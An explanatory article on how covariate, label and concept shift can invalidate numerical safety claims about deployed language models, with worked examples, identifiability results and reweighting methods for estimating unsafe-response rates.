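# Covariate, label and concept shift as threats to safety claims about language models

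## What are the three kinds of shift, and what does a safety claim assume about them?

Dataset shift means that the data a model receives in use differ in distribution from the data its developers trained or tested it on. Researchers usually distinguish three kinds: covariate shift, label shift and concept shift. They developed these distinctions for classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into classes, such as fraudulent and honest card payments. A classifier that was right 99% of the time in testing may do much worse once conditions change, and the three terms describe different ways they can change.

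A *safety claim* about a large language model is a statement, usually with a number, about how often the deployed model behaves unsafely, such as "fewer than 50 of every 100,000 responses are unsafe." The developer gets the number from *assessment data*, a collection of requests and the model's responses to them, which people have labelled. But the claim is about *deployment traffic*, the requests that reach the model in use, and people label very few of those. The claim can become wrong if any of three things changes between assessment and deployment: the mix of requests (covariate shift), the share of requests that are harmful (label shift), or the line between a safe and an unsafe response (concept shift).

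Engineers who certify physical systems write this kind of condition into their claims. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, explain that a safety claim about an autonomous vehicle holds only within its operational design domain, a description of the system and the environment it will work in. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain of a vehicle developed for the European market, so the safety guarantees may not hold when the vehicle encounters one. A general-purpose chat model has no such limits because anyone can type anything into it, so it is easy to make a safety claim about it without stating the conditions.

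### What goes into a safety figure

A *request* is everything the model receives before it responds, including the user's latest message, the earlier conversation, the operator's instructions, and any files or search results. A *response* is what the model then produces, including any actions it takes with tools. A *harmful* request is one for help in doing harm, and any other request is *benign*. The *safety standard* is the policy, law or body of knowledge someone uses to judge responses. A *verdict* is the judgement, under a given standard, that one response to one request is safe or unsafe.

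In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's flagship model, the main measure is the safe completion rate, which is how often the model's response and actions stay within OpenAI's own safety policies. The policies are the standard, but the grader that applies them can make mistakes. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), an earlier model scored 0.868 on hateful content, down from its predecessor's 0.943. OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Its policies permit such translations and had not changed, but the grader had misapplied them.

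These pieces combine into a single sum. Write P(x) for the share of traffic that request x makes up, M(r|x) for the probability that the model gives response r to it, and S(x, r) for the verdict, which is 1 if the response is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The chance of an unsafe response to request x is then

u(x) = Σ over r of M(r|x) × S(x, r)

and the *overall unsafe rate*, unsafe responses as a share of all requests, is

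U = Σ over x of P(x) × u(x).

A model's overall rate of unsafe answers is the average of its rate on each possible request, weighted by how common that request is. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) write a classifier's error rate in the same form, as the average of a loss over the joint distribution of inputs and labels.

A developer who measures U on assessment data and claims the same value for deployment traffic is assuming that P, M and S are all the same in deployment, or that any changes in them happen to cancel in the sum.

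The choice of P alone can change the figure by orders of magnitude. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on difficult conversations, chosen because existing models were not yet handling them well, and the model failed on about 18% of the harassment cases. On a sample resembling ordinary traffic, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns would potentially violate its harassment policy. The comparison is rough because the two measurements come from different pipelines, but the rates differ by a factor of about 300, and most of that difference must come from which requests were tested. OpenAI warns that error rates on the difficult set do not represent average traffic.

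The mix of test requests can already be wrong when a developer publishes a safety claim. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, note that hand-written, synthetic or adversarial prompts can be narrow or unrepresentative. OpenAI similarly says that developers build traditional evaluations with particular misbehaviours in mind, so the results may be less informative about how often a behaviour occurs across all of deployment. Moreno-Torres and colleagues would call this sample selection bias, which they treat as a cause of shift, alongside environments that change with time or place.

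A second figure, the *conditional unsafe rate*, is the share of harmful requests that receive an unsafe response. Either this rate or the overall rate can change while the other stays the same.

### The two factorisations and the three shifts

The classical definitions concern an input X and a single label Y. Their joint distribution splits in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

P(X, Y) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

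P(X) is how common each input is, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each label given the input. P(Y) is the share of each class, and P(X|Y) is how common each input is within a class. The joint distribution P(X,Y) always equals both P(X)P(Y|X) and P(Y)P(X|Y). Moreno-Torres and colleagues choose between the two forms based on whether X causes Y or Y causes X. In card fraud, the user's behaviour (X) determines whether there is fraud (Y), so they write P(X)P(Y|X). In medical diagnosis, the disease (Y) causes the symptoms (X), so they write P(Y)P(X|Y).

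Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays fixed. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The images look different, but the correct label for a pedestrian stays the same.

Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays fixed. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) illustrates it with a system that learns to read handwritten digits from 0 to 9 and then receives only binary numbers. Eight of the ten classes disappear, but the 0s and 1s look the same as before.

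Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), so the same input should now get a different label. In its strict form, P(X) does not change. This matters a good deal for safety because anyone who compares the data from before and after the change without looking at the labels will find the same distribution (Souza, dos Reis and colleagues, 2020, *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*).

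Label shift can change P(Y|X), which people can mistake for concept shift. Suppose an ambiguous question about a chemical makes up 1% of harmful requests and 0.01% of benign ones. If 1% of all traffic is harmful, then 100,000 requests include about 10 harmful and 10 benign copies of the question, so a given copy is harmful with probability of about one half. If the harmful share triples, there are about 30 harmful copies and 10 benign ones, and the probability rises to roughly three quarters. P(Y|X) has changed for that wording, although nobody has redefined harm and people with each purpose write as they did before.

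### One label in the classical scheme, two in language-model safety

A classifier's output is judged against one label, but evaluating a language model takes two, one for whether the request is harmful and one for whether the response is safe. For example, a model responds safely if it declines a harmful request, and unsafely if it answers a harmless question about medication with a dangerous dose. OpenAI's tests of Astra depend on first sorting requests into harmful and legitimate, because they separately measure how safely the model handles the harmful ones and how often it refuses the legitimate ones.

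Under the causal test of Moreno-Torres and colleagues, the two labels also have opposite causal directions. A person's purpose shapes the words they type, much as a disease shapes symptoms, so the harmfulness of the request comes before its text. The verdict comes last, when someone applies a standard to the finished request and response. Label shift therefore most naturally describes a change in the harmfulness of requests. Concept shift most often concerns the verdict, though a new policy can also change which requests count as harmful.

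Covariate, label and concept shift can each raise the share of unsafe responses. A rise is therefore not enough to show that label shift has occurred, though the two are often confused because the share of some label changes in both.

The classification of a shift also depends on what counts as part of the request. OpenAI's policies set stricter thresholds for users under 18 in areas such as sexual content and eating disorders, so the same answer can be acceptable for an adult and unacceptable for a teenager. An influx of teenagers is a change in the mix of requests if x includes the user's age, but it looks like a change of standard if the records hold only the text, because identical exchanges now receive different verdicts.

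A change to the model is not one of the three shifts. It alters M in the sum above but leaves P and S unchanged. If the verdict is treated as Y, P(Y|X) depends on both the model and the standard, so a new model version would look like concept shift under the classical scheme.

OpenAI's work on GPT-5.5 shows how a developer can isolate the model's contribution. Before release, the company took recent conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking, had GPT-5.5 rewrite the final turn, and labelled the new responses automatically, so that only the model changed and the requests stayed the same. The 0.056% figure for harassment came from this procedure and excludes the effect of the other safeguards used in production. OpenAI adds that such estimates reflect one point in time, that both traffic and its own evaluation pipelines drift, and that some of the estimates have significant biases. *Predicting LLM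 Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper on the method, gives results for categories of misbehaviour whose real frequency changed by more than half. The simulation came closer to the actual rate than the previous production rate did in 8 of 11 comparisons, and closer than tests on challenging prompts did in 4 of 4. These counts are small, but they suggest that realistic requests are useful even when they are slightly out of date.

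### A running example

Suppose that all the rates for a hypothetical model are known exactly, so there is no sampling error. Of the requests it receives, 1% are harmful. Of these, 90% are plain, meaning the user asks outright, and 10% are disguised, for instance as fiction or a professional enquiry. The model responds unsafely to 0.01% of benign requests, 1% of plain harmful requests and 10% of disguised ones.

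The conditional unsafe rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. The overall unsafe rate is 0.01 × 1.9% + 0.99 × 0.01% = 0.0289%, or about 29 per 100,000. The developer claims "fewer than 50 per 100,000", and this seems to leave a comfortable margin.

The table shows 100,000 requests under each shift. Each cell in the middle columns gives the number of requests before the slash and the expected number of unsafe responses after it.

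| Situation | Plain harmful | Disguised harmful | Benign | Overall, per 100,000 | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At assessment | 900 / 9 | 100 / 10 | 99,000 / 9.9 | 28.9 | 1.9% |
| Covariate shift | 600 / 6 | 400 / 40 | 99,000 / 9.9 | 55.9 | 4.6% |
| Label shift | 2,700 / 27 | 300 / 30 | 97,000 / 9.7 | 66.7 | 1.9% |
| Concept shift | 900 / 9 | 100 / 10 | 99,000 / 59.9 | 78.9 | 1.9% |

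In the covariate shift, users discover that disguises work, and the disguised share of harmful requests rises from 10% to 40%. Harmful requests are still 1% of traffic, the model is the same, and any given request would get the same verdict as before. The overall rate nearly doubles to about 56, although only 300 requests in 100,000 have changed form. The claim fails once the disguised share passes about a third.

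In the label shift, harmful requests rise from 1% to 3% of traffic, with the same nine-to-one split between plain and disguised. The model handles harmful requests as well as it did at assessment, so the conditional rate remains 1.9%. The overall rate rises to about 67 because there are more of these requests. The break-even point is a harmful share of about 2.1%.

The concept shift changes which responses count as unsafe, without changing the traffic. Suppose that 0.5% of requests are benign questions about the dose of some medicine, and that new medical guidance makes 10% of the model's usual answers unsafe. That adds 50 unsafe responses per 100,000 and brings the rate to about 79, the highest of the three shifts. Even if only about 4% of those answers failed under the new guidance, the extra 21 or so unsafe responses per 100,000 would be enough to break the safety claim. A team that monitored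 only the traffic would not detect the shift, because the requests and responses are the same as before.

Real shifts are unlikely to occur one at a time. Suppose 300 more disguised harmful requests replace benign ones, while the 900 plain harmful requests remain. The harmful share is now 1.3%, the disguised share of harmful requests is about 31%, and the overall rate is about 59. González and colleagues use the term "local covariate shift" for this pattern, in which one subgroup of a class grows and raises that class's share.

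When larger changes happen together, the rate rises by more than the sum of their separate effects, because the shares multiply. If harmful requests make up 3% of traffic and 40% of them are disguised, the rate is about 148 per 100,000. Adding the two separate increases to the starting figure gives about 94.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues mention, only for completeness, the case where P(Y) and P(X|Y) change together. They call such changes rarer than the others and, as of 2012, impossible to solve. Souza and colleagues find no reason to believe that these changes are rare. Their view looks more plausible for language models, because a widely shared trick for getting past a model's safeguards would tend to attract more people with harmful aims and also change how they write.

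### Where the terms come from, and how usage varies

In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues traced the term "covariate shift" to a paper published about ten years earlier. "Dataset shift" first appeared in *Dataset shift in machine learning* (2009), a collection edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues. Its opening chapter, by Amos Storkey, discusses what happens when training and test sets differ. Storkey defined covariate shift and prior probability shift, the older name for label shift, by which factor changes in each of the two factorisations. The book did not cover the third kind, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues added in their 2012 paper. They called it "concept shift", adapting the established term "concept drift" to match the other terms.

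They wrote their survey to standardize the field's terms, because researchers used the same name for different concepts and also gave a single concept several names. Some of the definitions they collected contradict each other. Most authors say that P(Y|X) stays fixed under covariate shift, but a paper that Chawla, one of the survey's authors, wrote with Cieslak defined covariate shift as a change in P(Y|X).

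The effort to standardize the terminology did not fully succeed. More than a decade later, González and colleagues still listed eight names for label shift, including "target shift", "global drift" and "class-prior change". Souza and colleagues report that researchers on data streams commonly call any change in distribution "concept drift", even if it leaves every label unchanged.

Careful definitions can also overlap. If the text of a request always reveals whether it is harmful, then a rise in the harmful share changes P(X) but leaves P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) unchanged, so it counts as both label shift and covariate shift. González and colleagues construct such a case and remove the ambiguity by requiring that P(X|Y) also change under covariate shift. The running example follows the same convention, so its covariate shift changes what harmful requests look like, while its label shift changes only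 how many there are.

A harder conflict concerns the disguised requests. González and colleagues would call their rise covariate shift, since the correct label for each request is unchanged. For problems in which the label causes the input, however, Moreno-Torres and colleagues define concept shift as a change in P(X|Y) while P(Y) stays the same. Anyone who thinks harmful purpose causes the wording would therefore have to call the same rise concept shift. A report of "concept shift" may thus mean that users have found new phrasings or that the rules for judging answers have changed, and the old verdicts need regrading only in the second case.

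## Why can unlabelled traffic alone not reveal the failure rate?

The table in the running example shows how many harmful requests the model receives and how many it answers unsafely. A real developer has no such table for deployment traffic, only labelled assessment data and a growing log of new requests and responses, almost all unlabelled. Labelling is slow and expensive, so it would be convenient to calculate the new failure rate from the log without it. A method that attempts this is called a *label-free estimator*.

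With a large enough log of unlabelled traffic, a developer can estimate the new mix of requests, P(X), as precisely as they like. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compares sets of prompts without using labels, for instance by how improbable the new prompts are under a statistical model of the old ones. It reports significant shifts over time, between groups of users and across regions. But a failure rate also depends on P(Y|X), which here is the chance that a request with a given wording is harmful, and the developer can't estimate that from the log.

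### One log, two failure rates

Suppose that 10% of the requests to a model are harmful. Half of the harmful requests and a tenth of the benign ones use the same ambiguous wording, such as a bare question about how a certain poison works. The model always answers the ambiguous question, and it refuses every request that is clearly harmful. Harmful assistance, meaning answers to people with harmful aims, is then 5% of traffic. (These shares are far higher than in the running example, which keeps the arithmetic easy.)

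Some months later, 20% of the logged traffic is ambiguous (up from 14%), 12.5% is clearly harmful (up from 5%), and 67.5% is clearly benign (down from 81%). The model behaves as before.

One developer assumes label shift, so harmful requests look the same as before and half of them are still clearly harmful. If that half makes up 12.5% of traffic, the other half of harmful requests makes up another 12.5%. The model answers all of the second group, so the developer concludes that harmful assistance has risen to 12.5% of traffic.

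A second developer assumes covariate shift, under which a given wording is as likely to be harmful as it was at assessment. At that time, 5 of every 14 ambiguous requests were harmful, and 5/14 of 20% is 7.1%.

| Share of all traffic | At assessment | Later, under label shift | Later, under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful, refused | 5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous and harmful, answered | 5% | 12.5% | 7.1% |
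| Ambiguous and benign, answered | 9% | 7.5% | 12.9% |
| Clearly benign | 81% | 67.5% | 67.5% |

Both developers used the same assessment data and the same log, and neither made an arithmetic error. The safety claim "harmful assistance is below 10% of traffic" would be false under label shift and true under covariate shift. Logging ten times as much traffic would only make the estimates of 20%, 12.5% and 67.5% more precise.

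Without any assumption about why people ask the ambiguous question, harmful assistance could be anywhere from 0% to 20% of traffic, because the log would look the same whether none or all of them meant harm.

Unlabelled traffic can sometimes refute label shift, because most changes in the mix of requests would not fit that assumption. If clearly harmful requests had stayed at 5% while ambiguous ones rose to 20%, the first developer would have had to give it up. The three shares in the log do fit it exactly, but this doesn't confirm label shift, because any mix of these three kinds of request is also compatible with covariate shift.

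The same caution applies to a developer who only wants to know whether the harmful share has changed. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) derives the condition under which a change in the inputs implies a change in the share of a class. The condition is again the label shift assumption, that P(X|Y) stays fixed.

### When is a failure rate identifiable?

A quantity is *identifiable* if the available data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. If they leave several, a larger sample of the same kind of data can't determine which is correct.

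Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, show when a classifier's accuracy on new data is identifiable. They assume the developer knows exactly the old distribution of inputs and labels and the new distribution of inputs. Their Proposition 1, which places no restriction on the classifier, states that accuracy on the new data is identifiable if and only if this knowledge, together with the assumptions about the shift, determines the new P(Y|X).

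The simple half of the proof is that a developer who knows the new P(Y|X) can calculate the chance that the classifier is wrong on each input, then average over the new inputs to get the failure rate.

For the other half, suppose that two versions of the new P(Y|X), A and B, both fit everything the developer knows. Choose a classifier that outputs 0 on inputs where A gives label 1 a higher probability than B does, and 1 where A gives it a lower probability. Wherever the versions disagree, this classifier is wrong more often under A, so the differences cannot cancel. Its overall error rate is therefore higher under A than under B, and the developer cannot tell which version is correct.

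The proof uses a classifier chosen so that its failure rate differs between the two assumptions, so it doesn't show that every model's failure rate is impossible to determine from unlabelled traffic. If the model in the example refused all ambiguous requests, harmful assistance would be zero under both assumptions, and the developer would know this without new labels. The developer would still not know how many benign requests the model refuses, which would be 7.5% of traffic under label shift and 12.9% under covariate shift.

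Covariate shift and label shift each meet the condition in Proposition 1. Under covariate shift, the new P(Y|X) is the same as the old one, provided the old data cover every kind of input in the new data. Under label shift, the developer can work out the new class shares from the new inputs, as the first developer did, and use them to calculate the new P(Y|X). Under either assumption, the developer can calculate a failure rate, for example by importance weighting, which gives old examples more weight if their kind has become more common.

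The developer still has to know which assumption is true. Corollary 1 of Garg and colleagues states that, without assumptions about the classifier, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. If two situations produce identical unlabelled data but have different failure rates, a label-free estimator will return the same answer for both and be wrong in at least one. This holds even if the developer knows that the shift is either covariate shift or label shift, but not which.

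### The same problem with two bell curves

Garg and colleagues illustrate the corollary with a classifier that sorts numbers into two classes (their Example 1). Numbers in class 0 follow a bell curve centred on μ₁, and numbers in class 1 follow one centred on μ₂, both with a standard deviation of 1. The share of numbers in class 0 is α in the old data and changes to β in the new data, while the two curves stay the same.

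Under label shift, class 0's share is now β. Under covariate shift, numbers around one of the centres have become more common, but each number is as likely to belong to class 0 as before.

The answers can differ by nearly a factor of two. Suppose the centres are two units apart, the old data are split evenly between the two curves, and the classifier assigns class 1 only to numbers above μ₂, the centre of the upper curve. It is wrong on about 26% of the old data, mostly on class 1 numbers below the cut-off. If the lower curve's share rises to 80%, the error falls to about 12% under label shift but only to about 23% under covariate shift. It falls further under label shift because class 1, which accounts for most of the mistakes, has become rare. Under covariate shift, a number between the two centres is still as likely as before to belong to class 1, so more of the mistakes remain.

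If the cut-off is halfway between the centres instead, the error is about 16% under both assumptions. Garg and colleagues state that the two errors differ for every classifier, which is too strong. Their proof has a wrong sign in one term, and correcting it gives

error under covariate shift − error under label shift = (α − β) × (O₁ − O₀).

At each point, the overlap between the two curves is the product of their heights divided by the height of the old mixture. O₁ is the integral of this overlap over the region where the classifier outputs 1, and O₀ is the integral over the region where it outputs 0. With an even split and a cut-off halfway, O₁ and O₀ are equal, and so are the errors. The corollary still holds after the correction, because it requires only one classifier whose errors differ.

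### When the text shows what the user wants

If the curves did not overlap, O₁ and O₀ would both be zero and the two assumptions would always give the same error. Similarly, if the harmful requests in the ambiguous group always contained some detail that the benign ones never did, the log would show four groups instead of three, and the developer could count the harmful requests that the model answered.

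If requests with the detail made up 12.5% of traffic, both kinds of shift would give the same rate of harmful assistance. Under covariate shift, every request with the detail is still harmful, so the rate is 12.5%. Under label shift, a quarter of all traffic is harmful and half of that has the detail, which again gives 12.5%. González and colleagues pointed out that in this situation one change can count as both kinds of shift.

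*Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) includes the general result that if the inputs determine the class, any new distribution is related to the old one by covariate shift. This result assumes that the definition of the class is fixed, so it doesn't cover a change in the safety standard. It also doesn't supply labels for types of request that nobody labelled at assessment, even if the inputs determine those labels.

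The text of many requests to language models doesn't show the user's intent, because the same sentence can come from a toxicology student or a poisoner. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) defines dual-use prompts as those in which the user's intent is neither clearly benign nor clearly malicious. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a test of how models handle such prompts, treats this unclear intent as the central ambiguity in deciding how much help a model should give. Reading the prompt more carefully won't resolve these cases if the missing fact is about the user.

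*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) studies shifts in variables that a model cannot observe. Some are outside the text, such as attributes of the writer. Others are in the text but missing from the numerical summary that a method uses to compare old and new data. Correcting only for the observable part of a shift can make performance on the new data look better than it is.

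Grouping questions together can lose information contained in their text. Suppose the ambiguous group in the example contains two kinds of question. Questions about doses were 4% of traffic at assessment, and three quarters of them were harmful. Questions about household chemicals were 10%, and a fifth of them were harmful. Together they made up the original 14% of traffic, including the 5% that was harmful. If all the growth to 20% comes from dose questions, harmful assistance rises to 9.5% of traffic. If it all comes from questions about household chemicals, harmful assistance rises to 6.2%. A developer who treats the two kinds as one group and assumes covariate shift gets 7.1% in both cases.

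Tasche proves that, in general, covariate shift can hold for the full inputs and fail once someone reduces them to fewer features. Label shift doesn't have this problem, because if the requests within each class keep the same distribution, so does any summary of them. A developer who relies on covariate shift therefore has a reason to keep as much detail about the inputs as possible, although more detail makes P(Y|X) harder to estimate.

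### Ranges, and standards that ignore intent

A developer who can't justify one assumption can report a range instead. Lin and colleagues assume that covariate shift would hold if they could observe the hidden variables as well as the text, then bound the error of an estimate based on the text alone. The bound depends partly on quantities the developer can calculate, such as how well the observable features predict the model's loss. It also depends on how strongly the hidden variables affect the loss and the shift. The developer has to assume plausible values for these effects, perhaps by comparison with variables they can measure.

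In the ambiguous-wording example, a developer might assume that between 25% and 65% of ambiguous requests are now harmful. Harmful assistance would then be between 5% and 13% of traffic. This range includes both earlier answers, but it is only as reliable as the developer's judgement in choosing 25% and 65% as the bounds.

The claim that harmful assistance is "at most 20%" needs no such judgement, but it is too loose to be much use. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* that a similar trade-off applies to prediction sets, the lists of plausible labels a classifier gives when it is unsure. A list of every possible label always includes the right one but gives no guidance. The paper constructs two cases with the same labelled old data and the same new inputs. The cases differ in whether the inputs in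 one region belong to a certain class. Even with unlimited unlabelled inputs, any rule that uses no labels from the new data and is reliable for every class in both cases must give needlessly long lists in one of them. The result concerns unrestricted shift, but guarantees are possible under covariate shift, label shift or some other assumption linking the old data to the new.

Another option is to change the safety claim so that it depends on the content of an answer, regardless of who wanted it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes a similar approach to training, in which a model learns to keep its output safe when the user's intent is unclear, instead of learning to decide between answering and refusing. In controlled experiments, models trained this way were safer on dual-use prompts than models trained to refuse.

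Under such a standard, the answer to the ambiguous question is acceptable either for everyone or for no one. The developer can then read the unsafe rate directly from the log, as 0% if the answer is acceptable and 20% if it is not. The answer still has to be judged, since *OpenSafeIntent* reports a high unsafe rate for responses that directly answer the original dual-use request. It would also be a mistake to present either figure as the share of traffic in which the model helped someone with harmful aims. That share depends on intent, so the developer still cannot tell whether it is 7.1% or 12.5%.

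### Learning from unlabelled data has the same limit

An older impossibility result is about training a classifier for the new data rather than estimating how well an existing one performs. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines which assumptions guarantee success for a learner with labelled examples from the old distribution and unlabelled examples from the new one. It considers three assumptions: covariate shift, similar distributions of old and new inputs, and the existence of a classifier of the type being trained that does well on both. The last two together guarantee success, but covariate shift combined with only one of them does not, whatever the learning algorithm.

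The proof uses a very fine grid, with the old examples on the odd points, all labelled 0, and the new examples on the even points. Any method that divides the line into intervals can barely distinguish the two sets of inputs. Covariate shift holds because no point appears in both sets, so no point can change its label. But the new points could all be labelled 0 or all labelled 1, and the learner receives the same data in both cases. Whatever classifier it produces, the error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so the classifier is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them.

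Ben-David and colleagues note that if the possible inputs far outnumber the sampled ones, the same input is unlikely to appear in both samples, and almost any pattern of labels is then consistent with covariate shift. This is relevant to free text, because long requests rarely recur word for word. A developer therefore learns little from assuming only that the same request keeps the same label. They also need to assume that similar requests have similar labels, and to choose a measure of similarity for which this is true.

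Ben-David and colleagues also describe two tasks that look identical to the learner. Reweighting the old examples to match the new inputs cuts the error from about 100% to nearly zero in the first task, but raises it from about zero to nearly 100% in the second, where the new inputs have the opposite labels.

In a later paper, *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner describe settings in which unlabelled examples from the new distribution provably help and can make up most of the examples the learner needs. But they also show that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows.

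### But don't these estimators often work?

A reasonable objection is that all this concerns worst cases, and that label-free estimators often give good answers. Garg and colleagues themselves provide some of the evidence. Their estimator, average thresholded confidence, predicts accuracy from the share of new inputs on which the classifier's confidence exceeds a cut-off. Its estimates of accuracy under natural shifts were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 1.6 points on Amazon reviews.

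An estimator works when its implicit assumption happens to hold. In some cases that assumption can be stated in advance, so this defence of the theorem is more than an excuse made after a failure. Garg and colleagues prove that their estimator is accurate for a simple artificial problem in which only the proportions of two groups of inputs change. The estimator can overstate accuracy if the inputs in each class instead cluster closer to the boundary between the classes.

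In their experiments, when the new images showed subtypes of a class that were absent from the old data, the average error of the estimates rose from 4.2 to 11.4 percentage points on one dataset and from 10.3 to 18.3 on another. The competing methods did worse. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) presents a newer estimator that generally outperforms representative earlier ones. It also warns that confidence can stop tracking accuracy under shift, and that models can agree more even while their predictions are consistently wrong.

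A good track record is evidence that the estimator's assumption tends to hold for shifts like the ones tested, though researchers needed labels from the new data to establish that record. Harmful requests may not shift in similar ways. People who want harmful answers try different wordings until one works, whereas blur in a photograph doesn't change in response to the classifier. If a model refuses clearly harmful requests, these people have a strong incentive to write like benign users, which increases the overlap that makes the failure rate unidentifiable. Success on image benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that the estimator would work on language model traffic.

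The errors are also large compared with the claimed failure rate, which in the running example is "fewer than 50 per 100,000", or 0.05%. The ImageNet error of 0.8 percentage points is 16 times that limit. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments and probably the closest of these tests to content moderation, the estimator of Garg and colleagues was off by 7.1 points. The errors might be much smaller where failures are rare, but we can't tell from these experiments, which measured overall accuracy on ordinary classification tasks.

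## If only the mix of requests changes, can the failure rate be recomputed without labels?

In principle, the failure rate can be recomputed without new labels. Under covariate shift, the old verdicts are still correct and only their proportions are out of date, so the developer can keep the verdicts and correct the proportions by importance weighting.

The overall unsafe rate in the new traffic is the sum of P_new(x) × u(x) over all requests, where u(x) is the chance of an unsafe response to request x. Multiplying and dividing each term by P_old(x) gives

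U_new = Σ over x of P_old(x) × w(x) × u(x), where w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x).

The failure rate on the new traffic is a weighted average over the old requests, so the developer can estimate it from the assessment data. If f is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, the estimate is the average of w(x) × f over all the assessed requests, where w(x) is the probability of request x in the new traffic divided by its probability in the old. The new traffic affects only the weights, and calculating them requires no labels.

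One of three conditions that have to hold is that the same request carries the same risk as before. This is true for a language model if the model and the safety standard are unchanged and x includes everything the verdict depends on. The condition can fail if the verdict depends on the user's intent or age but the log contains only the text.

Another condition is overlap, meaning that every kind of request in the new traffic also had some chance of appearing in the assessment data. Otherwise P_old(x) is zero for some requests and their weight is undefined. Definitions of covariate shift often omit this condition. For example, the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines covariate shift without it and lists overlap separately, as an assumption of methods that adapt a model using unlabelled new data.

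Finally, the developer must be able to estimate the weights. This is simple when requests fall into a few recognisable kinds and much harder when they are free text.

### A worked correction

Suppose a test set of 1,000 harmful prompts matches the running example, and the share of harmful requests that are disguised then rises from 10% to 40%.

| Kind of prompt | Prompts tested | Old share | New share | Weight | Unsafe responses | Weighted total |
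|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 900 | 90% | 60% | 0.67 | 9 | 6 |
| Disguised | 100 | 10% | 40% | 4 | 10 | 40 |

The weighted total is 46 in 1,000, so the estimated conditional unsafe rate is 4.6%. This equals the true rate after the shift, and the developer needed no new labels to calculate it. However, the calculation assumes the developer can count the plain and disguised harmful requests in the log. That is optimistic, because people disguise harmful requests to make them look benign.

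The correction costs precision, because 100 prompts now have to represent 40% of harmful requests. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted prompts that would be about as informative:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (900 × 0.67² + 100 × 4²) = 1,000,000 / 2,000 = 500.

Even 500 is too high here, because it is calculated as if all prompts were equally variable, while the heavily weighted ones also fail most often. The estimate has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, the same as a fresh random sample of about 300 harmful requests would give.

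The running example assumed that all rates were known exactly, but in a real test of this size, the 95% interval for the rate of unsafe responses to harmful requests would run from roughly 2.2% to 7.0%. If harmful requests are still 1% of traffic and benign ones still add 9.9 unsafe responses per 100,000, the overall rate is between 32 and 80 per 100,000. The claim of "fewer than 50" could therefore be true or false, even though all three conditions hold.

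A developer who expects such a shift can prepare for it, because the assessment data don't have to resemble the old traffic. With 500 prompts of each kind, the weights after the shift would be 1.2 and 0.8. The standard error would be 0.6 points, half as large as with the same number of labels on a sample that matches the old traffic.

Reweighting has the same weakness when applied to responses. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) collects failures from a model altered to fail more often, with 124 in one batch of 1,024 responses. It then weights each failure by the target model's probability of writing it divided by the altered model's. The estimate's variance is large when a few failures have most of the weight, and a batch of practical size can miss failures that the altered model rarely produces. The paper therefore uses this estimate only as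 a cross-check on another method.

### Requests that nobody assessed

Suppose instead that 2% of traffic, or 2,000 out of 100,000 requests, is of a kind that did not exist at assessment, perhaps because the operator has connected the model to a new tool. Nobody has judged the model's responses to these requests, so they could add anywhere from 0 to 2,000 unsafe responses to a total that the safety claim limits to 50.

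If the other 98% of traffic keeps its original mix, it contributes about 28 unsafe responses. The claim is then true only if the model fails on fewer than about 1.1% of the new requests. The developer can't tell whether it does from the old verdicts without assuming that the new requests resemble some of the old ones.

Importance weighting doesn't reveal the gap. It averages only over assessed requests, so the new kind drops out and the estimate is 28 per 100,000, as if the model never failed on it. The one clue is that the exact weights average 0.98 over the assessment data, whereas they would average 1 if overlap held. If the developer rescales the weights to average 1, as is common, this clue disappears and the estimate returns to 29, as if the model failed on the new requests as often as on the rest.

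### Predicting failures instead of reweighting them

Another approach is to use the old verdicts to train a predictor g(x) of how likely the model is to fail on request x, then average its predictions over the new traffic. Lin and colleagues describe a standard way of combining this with importance weighting, called a doubly robust estimate:

estimate = average of g(x) over the new traffic + average of w(x) × (f − g(x)) over the assessment data.

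The second term corrects the estimate using the predictor's errors on the old data, reweighted to match the new mix. If covariate shift and overlap hold, the estimate is right on average when either the weights or the predictor is right.

Suppose the predictor correctly estimates a 1% failure rate for plain prompts but estimates only 5% for disguised ones, half the true rate. Its average over the new mix of harmful requests is 2.6%. Disguised prompts make up a tenth of the test set, have a weight of 4, and failed 5 points more often than predicted, so the correction adds 2 points and raises the estimate to the correct 4.6%. If the developer had also left all the weights at 1, the correction would add only half a point, for an estimate of 3.1%.

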